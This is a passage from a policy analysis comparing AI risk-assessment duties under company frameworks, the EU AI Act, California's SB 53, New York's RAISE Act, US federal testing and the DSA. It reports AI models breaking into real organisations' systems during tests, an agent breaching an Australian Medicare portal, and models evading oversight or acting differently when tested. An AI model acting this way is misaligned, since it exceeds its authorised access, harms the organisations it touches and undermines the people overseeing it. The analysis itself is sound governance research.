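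Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite, adding "harmful manipulation" to its framework in version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests involving human participants.

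Google DeepMind (2026) later explained how such a test works. Researchers record what participants believe about a subject, then randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group gets no AI, one talks to a model without explicit instructions to manipulate, and one talks to a model with such instructions. Afterwards the researchers measure the participants' attitudes again, observe their behaviour and explain the experiment to them. The results show how often the model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

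An experiment of this kind shows whether a model can change one person's mind in one conversation, but not what happens when a model talks to half the electorate while newspapers report on it. The company accepts that the research is at an early stage and labels its threshold "exploratory", but its tests show that persuasion can be measured.

The two companies also treat slow harms differently. Harm from manipulation tends to develop slowly, and people can defend themselves against it. Under OpenAI's criteria, this counts against tracking the risk. Google DeepMind tracks the risk and considers its slow pace when deciding how strongly to protect the model's weights from theft. Google DeepMind's approach seems better, because a slow harm may need weaker precautions but someone still has to notice it.

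OpenAI has since set risk tiers for harmful manipulation, although it had judged persuasion unsuitable for its main framework. The tiers appear in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 that explains how the company's practices match legal requirements, including the EU's Code of Practice. The document also has tiers for loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI's own criteria hadn't changed, so the most likely reason for the manipulation tiers is the Code, which makes assessing that risk compulsory.

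### How an outside study scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, quotations and suggested improvements for each company on each criterion.

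Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
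| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall score of 54% is consistent with equal weighting of the four areas, which average 53.75%. If so, risk identification makes up a quarter of the total, and a company with excellent governance could score well overall despite a narrow list of risks. The risk identification scores are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking to the range of risks a company tracks.

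Most companies scored close to zero for committing to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had no process for detecting new threats. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a workstream for "unknown unknowns". The nearest equivalent in its current version is a general risk assessment, with periodic reviews of the tracked categories. Meta's current framework is more specific and provides for workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes.

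Every company also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words with no measurable meaning, such as "severe" or "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues add that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

The study criticises companies for weakening commitments without a clear explanation, because outsiders then can't tell a reasonable change from a retreat. By that standard, OpenAI justifies its exclusions better than most. It keeps a change log, names the risks it has moved and gives reasons, though its explanation for persuasion is incomplete. Meta describes the kind of catastrophic harm it excludes but gives no examples in its criteria. Google DeepMind gives reasons for the areas it tracks but doesn't list the ones it considered and rejected, so readers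 can't check those decisions.

The scores are based on what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and on whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study predates the current frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so its results for those companies are out of date.

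### Does a company have to measure a risk before tracking it?

The companies have a practical argument for their criteria. If a framework listed "damage to democracy" without a threat model or a test, the staff evaluating a new model wouldn't know what to look for, which result should stop the release, or whether a safeguard had worked. They might write only a few reassuring paragraphs about the risk. Meta says its criteria are meant to make the framework "implementable" and its decisions evidence-led. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size.

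Events in 2026 support this argument. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It tightened security and monitoring, and kept many Astra research jobs paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the threshold, the first to do so. A company is more likely to make such expensive decisions if it has agreed in advance which result would require them.

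The main objection to tracking only measurable risks is that the choice then depends on which tests are available, not on how great the danger is. For example, OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons off its tracked list, apparently because they are so hard to study, even though a nuclear attack could easily meet its definition of severe harm.

The companies also influence which risks can be measured, since they decide which tests to fund. Manipulation became easier to measure because Google DeepMind ran experiments on it. A company that would rather not find a problem could neglect the research and then truthfully say that no good test exists. This neglect can also happen without bad faith, because busy researchers will naturally improve the tests they already have rather than develop new ones. OpenAI partly addresses this by promising to develop threat models and tests for the risks on its research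 list, but it sets no deadline.

The August pause also supports the objection, because part of the pressure to slow down came from something that had already gone wrong rather than from a threshold. The second reason OpenAI gave for the pause was an incident involving Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

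Some companies act on a risk even when they can't measure it reliably. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

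One of Google DeepMind's capability levels resembles the old American rule on worst-case analysis, in that doubt about a risk leads to an assessment. A model reaches this level if it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" a serious loss of human control.

Meta assesses the risk of people losing control of an AI system by asking whether the company could lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in use. It can test for both, for example by checking whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Meta doesn't try to list every catastrophe that could follow a loss of control, because many of them may be unforeseeable. It assumes that if control failed, catastrophic harm would follow eventually.

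These examples suggest that the practical argument justifies less than the companies use it for. It makes sense to require a reliable test before setting a threshold that automatically stops a release, since a vague threshold would either never apply or apply to everything, but it makes little sense to require one before examining a risk at all. A company could study an unmeasurable risk through scenarios, experts' estimates and a list of warning signs, and publish the result without setting a threshold. Its reports would be longer and have some weak chapters, and it would have less time for the risks it can already test.

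Slow loss of control over institutions would still be difficult to track, because each developer sees only how people use its own models. But a developer could follow a few indicators, such as how many public bodies let its models make decisions without an official reviewing them.

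## When the assessment takes place: training, internal use, release and later change

A company can track the right risk and still assess it too late. An assessment that is due only when a model goes on sale need not cover harm the model causes while the company is training it, testing it or using it internally.

The timing of an assessment matters more because companies often add safeguards only at release. Testers usually measure a model's hacking ability without the filters that the public version will have. The release assessment may then record a low residual risk for a model that has already run for weeks without the safeguards that keep the risk low.

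The DPIA comes earliest of the EU's duties, but it leaves out most catastrophic harm. A company must complete it before processing any personal data, which for a model trained on web text means before training.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Under the AI Act, a provider must finish the conformity assessment of a high-risk system before first supplying the system in the EU or putting it into service. Putting it into service includes using it in-house for its intended purpose, so a bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own branches has the same duty as a company that sells one.

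Article 2 exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts any "research, testing or development activity" before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. This second exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation. If a company designs a test as a simulation but the system reaches real computers by mistake, the test probably doesn't count as a real-world one, so the exemption would still apply.

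Under the Act's preamble, the duties for general-purpose models also shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An AI company that uses an unreleased model to speed up its research could rely on this passage. A regulator might reply that a model that writes the code for the company's products is essential to those products.

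The European Commission learns of some models before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the 10^25 threshold or the provider learns that it will. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to run lighter tests during development, at points they set in advance. The full assessment isn't due until release, so the Commission may know for months that a powerful model exists without having an account of its dangers.

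After release, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment if the provider makes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning from new data, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

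But a system can become more dangerous without changing. Suppose the grid-control software in the earlier example passed its assessment when it had one customer, and 39 more operators then bought the same version. A joint outage across 40 grids would now be possible. The provider might notice the danger through its monitoring after sale, but it wouldn't have to repeat the conformity assessment.

### California's Senate Bill 53

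The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies earlier, once a company has begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It calls such companies "frontier developers". The threshold is ten times the EU's and includes the computation for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500m in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment and no sales would have to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but wouldn't have to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk.

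The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1bn in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
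- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition covers risks from a model's development, storage, use and deployment, so in principle it has no timing gap, but the duties that rely on it don't all apply at every stage. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. When it deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment.

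The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law doesn't define internal use or specify what the assessment must contain, so both depend largely on the developer's own framework. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

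Even so, this differs in an important way from a rule triggered only by release. If a company keeps its most capable model for its own researchers, California should still receive some information about the danger.

### What "single incident" leaves out

The 50-death figure is far lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the words "single incident" and the list of three kinds of conduct exclude some much larger losses. The table applies the definition to some invented cases.

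| Harm | Total loss | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps one attacker release a nerve agent | 60 deaths | Yes |
| A model helps ten unconnected attackers do the same, each killing 40 people | 400 deaths | No, if each attack is a separate incident |
| Unsupervised AI agents defraud two million people of $1,000 each | $2bn | Only if the whole campaign is one incident |
| A model gives bad medical advice for several years | Thousands of deaths | No |
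| A faulty model causes a blackout across 40 grids | Hundreds of deaths | Probably not, since a malfunction isn't on the list |

The limit matters least for weapons, because a company that studies whether its model could help to kill 60 people will learn most of what it needs to know about attacks that kill 40. It matters more for fraud and bad advice, where the damage may never occur in one large event, so an assessment of large events may never cover it.

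A practical reason for the wording is that a single incident has a date, a place and a cause that investigators can look into, whereas an increase in deaths over several years may have many causes. But that is a better reason to limit a duty to report incidents than to limit an assessment of what might happen.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and a requirement for a yearly independent audit. The original's threshold for critical harm was 100 deaths or serious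 injuries, twice California's, but it identified large developers by their spending on computation, so it could have covered a well-funded start-up with no revenue.

The amended version copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. It differs mainly in supervision. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the regulator must agree to any alternative schedule for the summaries on internal use. The regulator may also consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for more information about training and testing without new legislation. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI models.

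One duty applies before training. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Separate duties, which apply later, address what the model might do.

### The federal framework

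The US government's arrangement is voluntary and also centres on release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told officials to create a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order says it authorises no mandatory licensing.

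That period starts earlier than one tied to public release, since trusted partners may get a model first, but the company may already have used the model internally for months by then. The trigger is also narrow, because a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not clearly meet it.

The public knows almost nothing about what officials examine once they have access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government had finalised the framework in August but not published it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework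 Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and points out that even which models it covers is unclear. There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since a developer could train a model to score below the threshold and an attacker could learn what to look for. Those reasons don't obviously apply to a list of the kinds of harm officials consider. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether the framework has a scope gap.

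| Regime | Training and testing | Internal use | Release | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Exempt, except for real-world tests | Full assessment before the provider uses the system for its intended purpose | Full assessment | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Notice to the Commission; lighter tests under the Code | Partly excluded by the preamble | Full assessment | Updated assessment and report |
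| California | A framework, for large developers | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Public report | New report after a substantial modification |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California, plus a filing on identity and ownership | As in California, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule | Public report | New report after a substantial modification |
| US federal framework | Developers may ask whether a model is covered | No known duty | Voluntary access beforehand | Not public |

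### Incidents during tests

Several incidents in 2026 show that a model can do harm before its release. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The company had reviewed its records after OpenAI reported a similar problem, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records its first search had missed. The testers had told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

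In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning by disregarding signs that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

The AI Act didn't require an assessment before these tests, because it exempts testing before release. Three of the models would have needed a full assessment later, before they reached the market. The fourth was an internal research model that Anthropic didn't intend for general release, so a duty tied to release might never have applied to it.

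California's law was already in force, and requires large developers to have a framework that covers internal use. It is unclear whether a security test counts as internal use. If it does, the company would have had to consider whether a model might evade control or carry out an unsupervised cyberattack, but only if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. A model that attacks a small company by mistake could also attack a hospital by mistake, so a careful assessor might still have found the problem.

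A duty to assess earlier might still not have been enough. All four incidents happened during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so the company was already doing the kind of assessment the duty would require. It acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Part of the problem was the method, which a wider scope wouldn't fix.

The numbers suggest what kind of check would have helped. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test records and found three incidents, which comprised six runs, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent and that rate held, the chance that a trial of 1,000 runs would reveal nothing would be

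(1 − 1/23,500)^1,000 ≈ 96%

The runs weren't all independent, since four of them attacked the same target. Even so, a small trial of the models would probably have missed the danger, while a check of the network connection could have found the misconfiguration. Anthropic says the incidents wouldn't have happened if its test environments had been isolated as intended, and it has since set requirements for partners that test models without safeguards.

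Isolation isn't always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access for a security test. The model then took unauthorised actions online. Such a test needs a plan for limiting damage, as well as a judgement about whether the model is safe to release.

### The Australian Medicare breach

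In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a portal for Medicare data. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Whether an assessment was due beforehand depends on how OpenAI was using the agent. If it was running a model it had already deployed, California's law would have required a public report by the time of deployment. If it was using an unreleased model internally, the law would have required only the framework and the confidential summaries. OpenAI would not have had to examine the risk of a breach of this size in either case, because the law covers only catastrophic risks.

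The law probably didn't require a report to California afterwards either. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A breach with minor effects would probably meet neither test, and a report to California wouldn't have informed Australia. An earlier or wider assessment might not have prevented the breach, but a duty to report serious intrusions to the affected country would have shortened the delay.

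### Which incidents lead to action

Incident reports are supposed to catch what assessments miss. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues drew on rules in fields such as public health and finance to write eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They tested the criteria on ten documented cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert, and three for neither. One of those three was an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

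The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. They worked less well for harm that accumulates. In one case, thousands of people used an image generator to make sexualised pictures of others without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 pictures an hour. A single picture wouldn't have met the threshold, but the criteria allowed assessors to combine incidents with a shared cause. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law has no such provision. EU rules require financial companies to combine related computer failures.

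They also criticise California's law and the AI Act for mostly requiring reports only after harm has happened. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, California requires a report only if death or bodily injury follows. A developer that discovers the theft may never learn what the thief did with the model, and the person injured does not see the theft. International health rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring notification of even a single case.

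The paper recommends tracking changes in the rate of continuous harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users (0.07%) show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that share rose to 0.1%, more than 200,000 additional people would be affected, although there might be no single incident to report. A regulator could set a limit on the increase and require an investigation when a company exceeds it. Regulators would first need common definitions, because companies measure such harms differently.

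The evidence is only suggestive, because the study covers just ten cases and other assessors might have classified them differently. The study also tested its own criteria rather than the laws, so its criticisms of the laws come from comparing their wording with the cases. Still, the wording does support the main criticism. If a release assessment omits gradual harm and the later reporting duty applies only after a discrete disaster, the company is never required to examine the gradual harm.

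### The case for waiting until release

Release is a convenient trigger for an assessment because outsiders can see it. A regulator can check whether a company published a report on the day its model went on sale, but it can't easily tell when researchers began to rely on an unfinished model. Release also exposes many more people to the model, and if the company publishes the weights, it can't take them back. An assessment before training would be partly guesswork, because nobody yet knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

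Requiring assessments earlier could also burden research. A laboratory may make hundreds of experimental versions of one large model and discard nearly all of them. Under California's definition, which counts the computation used for both the original training and fine-tuning, each version could count as a frontier model. If each one needed a full assessment, researchers might run fewer experiments, including safety experiments.

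These arguments are strongest against requiring a full assessment of each model before release, and weaker against a lighter duty. California's summaries are due every three months, so a company can cover a hundred experiments in one document. Companies also know early roughly how much computation they will use, and both the EU's notification rule and New York's filing depend on a company being able to tell that it is covered before it has a product to sell. California has told its technology department, when it suggests changes to the law's definitions, to favour those that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

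Verification is the harder problem, but it may be solvable. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors can check limits on how companies develop frontier models, not only on how they deploy them. Auditors could inspect records of large training runs, internal agents' permissions and the isolation of test environments without judging every experiment.

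If assessment is expensive and only release triggers it, a company also has an incentive to avoid or postpone it by keeping its most capable model in-house, where the model may have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's own systems. It is probably better to keep the full assessment at release and add a short, earlier one for the largest developers, covering what the model can access, who is monitoring it and how to stop it.

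## Whether the assessments together cover what each leaves out

The main defence of a narrow assessment is that another law covers what it leaves out. A data protection authority doesn't need to study pathogens if another body is required to. One way to test this defence is to take a single harm and check whether any of the assessments covers it.

The table does this for three harms: an attacker designs a pathogen with a specialised biology model such as ESM3; AI control software fails on many electricity networks at once; and public institutions hand over so many decisions to AI systems that elected governments gradually lose control of them. "Content only" means the rule covers the harm, but the activity behind it doesn't make an assessment obligatory. "Trigger only" means the reverse.

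| Regime | Pathogen from a specialised model | Joint failure of grid software | Gradual loss of public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | Neither | Trigger only, if the software uses household data | Trigger only |
| EIS | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| AI Act conformity assessment | Neither | Trigger; content disputed | Trigger only |
| FRIA | Neither | Neither | Trigger only |
| AI Act systemic-risk assessment | Content only | Trigger, if built on a top general-purpose model; content at the developer's judgement | Trigger; content at the developer's judgement |
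| Frontier safety frameworks | Content only | Trigger only, if built on such a company's model | Trigger only |
| California's SB 53 | Content only | Trigger only, if built on a frontier model | Trigger only |

The EIS row assumes that no federal agency builds, funds or approves the system. The US federal framework for testing models isn't in the table because the government has kept its contents secret.

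None of the 21 cells clearly combines a trigger with mandated content. Together, the assessments do still cover many ordinary harms. If biased hiring software rejects an applicant, two assessments should cover the harm, because the applicant is a data subject under the GDPR and hiring is a listed use under the AI Act.

### Harms that fall between the laws

Three of the regimes cover biological weapons, but they apply to large general-purpose models, and ESM3 works only with proteins. Training even its largest version probably took about a hundredth of the computation needed to meet California's threshold. If the attacker used a leading chatbot instead, all three regimes would normally require an assessment of the danger. Making a biological weapon is a crime with either model, but the ban doesn't require anyone to find out how much a model would help an attacker.

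The conformity assessment matters most for the electricity failure, but the provider itself decides whether to look for a shared fault. If the software runs on another company's general-purpose model, each company may also rely on the other to look for it. The model's developer can argue that the high-risk rules cover grid safety, while the software provider can argue that the developer is responsible for faults in the model. Both arguments follow from the assessments' narrow scopes, and neither company would have examined the joint failure.

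Gradual loss of public control triggers the most assessments. A ministry that automates decisions about benefits will usually need a DPIA and a FRIA, and its supplier will need a conformity assessment. Each assessment covers one system and the people it affects. Suppose 1,000 public offices adopt AI, and each plans to hire ten experienced officials if it has to switch its system off. If 2,000 such people are available, each plan is reasonable on its own. But if all the offices had to return to manual work at the same time, they would need 10,000. Even careful assessments at every office could fail to identify this shortage, because no single office would cause it.

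Somebody would have to compare the assessments to notice such a problem. The European Commission proposed a limited step toward this in its digital omnibus package. Its AI Office would supervise the AI that very large platforms and search engines use, which would help the Commission coordinate the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The proposal wouldn't help with grid software or ministries.

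### The case for narrow scope

The first argument for narrow scope is that attention is limited. A team with 1,000 hours can give five risks 200 hours each, or fifty risks 20 hours each. If only five of the fifty matter, a team that examines them all uses 900 hours on the other 45, and managers and ministers may miss the serious findings among the rest.

A narrow duty is also easier to check. An inspector can establish whether a company measured its hiring software's error rates for men and women, but would find it much harder to prove that the company gave too little thought to the software's effects on society. A company may also lack the expertise for a broader assessment. A software firm knows how often its program fails, but it probably doesn't know how engineers would restart a national grid, so its opinion on that may be worth little.

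Litigation is a particular concern in the United States, where opponents of a project can sue over an inadequate environmental statement. Each subject the statement must cover gives them another possible ground. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) lists possible lawsuits among the factors that may make statements longer. The 656 final statements in its sample averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447, and their appendices averaged another 1,042. Under the regulations at the time, the main text was normally supposed to be under 150 pages. In 2018, the only year for which the Council separated the main text from supporting material, about 19% of statements had a main text that short.

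Environmental impact statements also take years to finish. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports a median of 2.8 years for statements finished from 2019 to 2024, and 2.2 years for those finished in 2024 alone. These times include pauses, some of which the applicant or Congress may have caused. Only about 1% of NEPA reviews are full statements.

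In a June announcement, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to shorten its own statements by writing Congress's page limits and two-year deadline into its rules and leaving out "speculative or indirect effects unrelated to the action itself" (EPA, 2026). It said that the average statement ran to 661 pages and took four years. A few very long reviews pull these averages above the medians, and the Council considers the median a better guide to how long a typical statement takes.

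None of these figures isolates the burden of a wider scope. Some of the pages are public comments and the agency's replies. The statement on the Utah railway ran to more than 3,600 pages without fully analysing the extra drilling, so a long statement isn't necessarily a broad one. The environmental group CATF (2026) links the page limits that Congress set in 2023 to modestly shorter statements on energy projects. The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes weakening NEPA, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of project delays.

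The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that complying with the proposed AI Act would cost €100m to €500m in total by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verification could cost another 2–5%. The table breaks the cost down for a single provider. The figures for each system come from the Commission, and the quality management figures come from CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the Commission's cost study.

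| Task | One-off cost | Recurring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements, per system | €6,000–7,000 | €5,000–8,000 |
| Verifying compliance, per system | €3,000–7,500 | No separate figure |
| Quality management, for a company that has none | €193,000–330,000 | €71,400 a year |

On these figures, a company with one high-risk system and no quality management would initially pay between €202,000 and €344,500, more than 95% of it to set up quality management procedures. The Commission's estimate left those procedures out. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that counting them would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had them.

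The estimates are for the 2021 draft, and actual costs may be higher. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the Act has been a heavier burden than the EU expected. It attributes this to missing standards and guidance, and to delays in designating the authorities and the bodies that check systems. None of those problems comes from the number of risks a provider must examine.

So cost is a good argument against creating more procedures, but a weaker one against adding a scenario or two to an assessment that a company must do anyway. Still, a serious study of a joint failure on 40 grids could easily cost more than the Commission's whole estimate for one system, and lawmakers would have to decide who should pay for it. The arguments about attention and competence support giving that study to someone other than the software provider, but not leaving it undone.

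### A broad duty for online platforms

The EU took the opposite approach with the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to look every year for systemic risks from their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental health, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Outside auditors check their work, and the companies publish the results.

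Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, searched the 2026 reports from 12 services and found that companies had added new subjects. Most companies had described AI as an emerging threat in 2025, but by 2026 they were considering generative AI in connection with many harms. Google added risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime. Snapchat's changes followed detailed EU guidelines on protecting children, though, so specific instructions may have contributed more than the broad duty did.

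Other passages are less informative. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. Such a count measures what a company has done but not how much of the problem remains. The comparison can miss relevant passages because the search tool looks for exact words, and it can't show whether users became safer.

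In late 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that two companies' assessments were shallow. The companies can still contest these findings. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the feed can keep recommending similar videos, for instance about sadness or body image, to someone who has watched a few. The Commission thinks TikTok didn't adequately assess how its system's design creates or worsens this danger.

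The other case concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), people in the EU have seen these advertisements billions of times. Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual reports. But the Commission preliminarily found that Meta hadn't properly assessed how likely or severe the risk was, or examined common tactics such as AI-generated videos in which a public figure seems to recommend an investment.

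These cases suggest that a broad duty gets more subjects into the reports but doesn't ensure that anyone examines them closely. It does let a regulator object when a company covers a subject superficially. Under a rule that covered only personal data, Meta could have left out most of the harm from scam advertisements, and the Commission would have had no assessment of that harm to criticise.

The same duty may now apply to OpenAI. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as large enough for the DSA's extra rules. Article 34 would require OpenAI to consider ChatGPT's effects on elections, even though the company dropped persuasion from its own framework.

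### The dispute over Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced an investigation (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It covers whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a separate assessment beforehand, as the DSA requires for features with a critical impact on a platform's risks.

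Vergnolle, who has written a forthcoming study of the case, says none of X's three annual reports mentions or assesses Grok as a risk. In one report, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a "low risk item", saying the company's controls were managing it.

The legal question is whether Grok belongs to the service that X had to assess. Vergnolle examined how each of Grok's three variants is connected to X, both legally and technically, and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. This is one scholar's reading, and the Commission's investigation was still open in early December. In its 2026 report, X accepts that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir found that the report mostly treats such images as content people make elsewhere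 and bring to the platform.

If Vergnolle is right, the omission came from X's choice of which products to examine, not from a scope gap. Article 34 already covered illegal images, so a longer list of harms would have made no difference. A company could narrow its assessment the same way under any of the regimes in the table, for example by treating an AI agent as separate from the model that runs it. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define clearly what counts as a related system.

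### From naming a risk to reducing it

We can tell from a rule's wording that an assessment was not required to cover a risk, but not that requiring it would have reduced the risk. For that, the assessor would have had to examine the risk, recognise the danger and persuade the organisation to act. If each step had a 70% chance of success, the requirement would reduce the risk only about a third of the time.

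The platforms seem to have failed at different steps. According to Vergnolle, X didn't examine Grok. Meta named the scam risk but, according to the Commission, didn't assess it properly, and the risk remained largely unchanged over the four reports. Pornhub considered checking every visitor's age but refused, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. BP likewise had a worst-case figure before the Deepwater Horizon spill but was still unprepared.

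This evidence probably makes broad duties look worse than they are, because regulators and journalists focus mostly on failures. In the UK, Snap improved its assessment of My AI after the regulator objected. The evidence also lacks a comparison group of similar platforms under a narrower law.

Under the rules, nobody is clearly required to assess the three harms in the table. The claim that an assessment would have reduced the danger is an inference. It is most plausible for the grid software, because a provider that noticed the shared fault could easily send updates to a few operators first. It is weakest for gradual loss of public control, because many separate institutions would still have to change course even after a good assessment.

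### Why assessors underestimate risks

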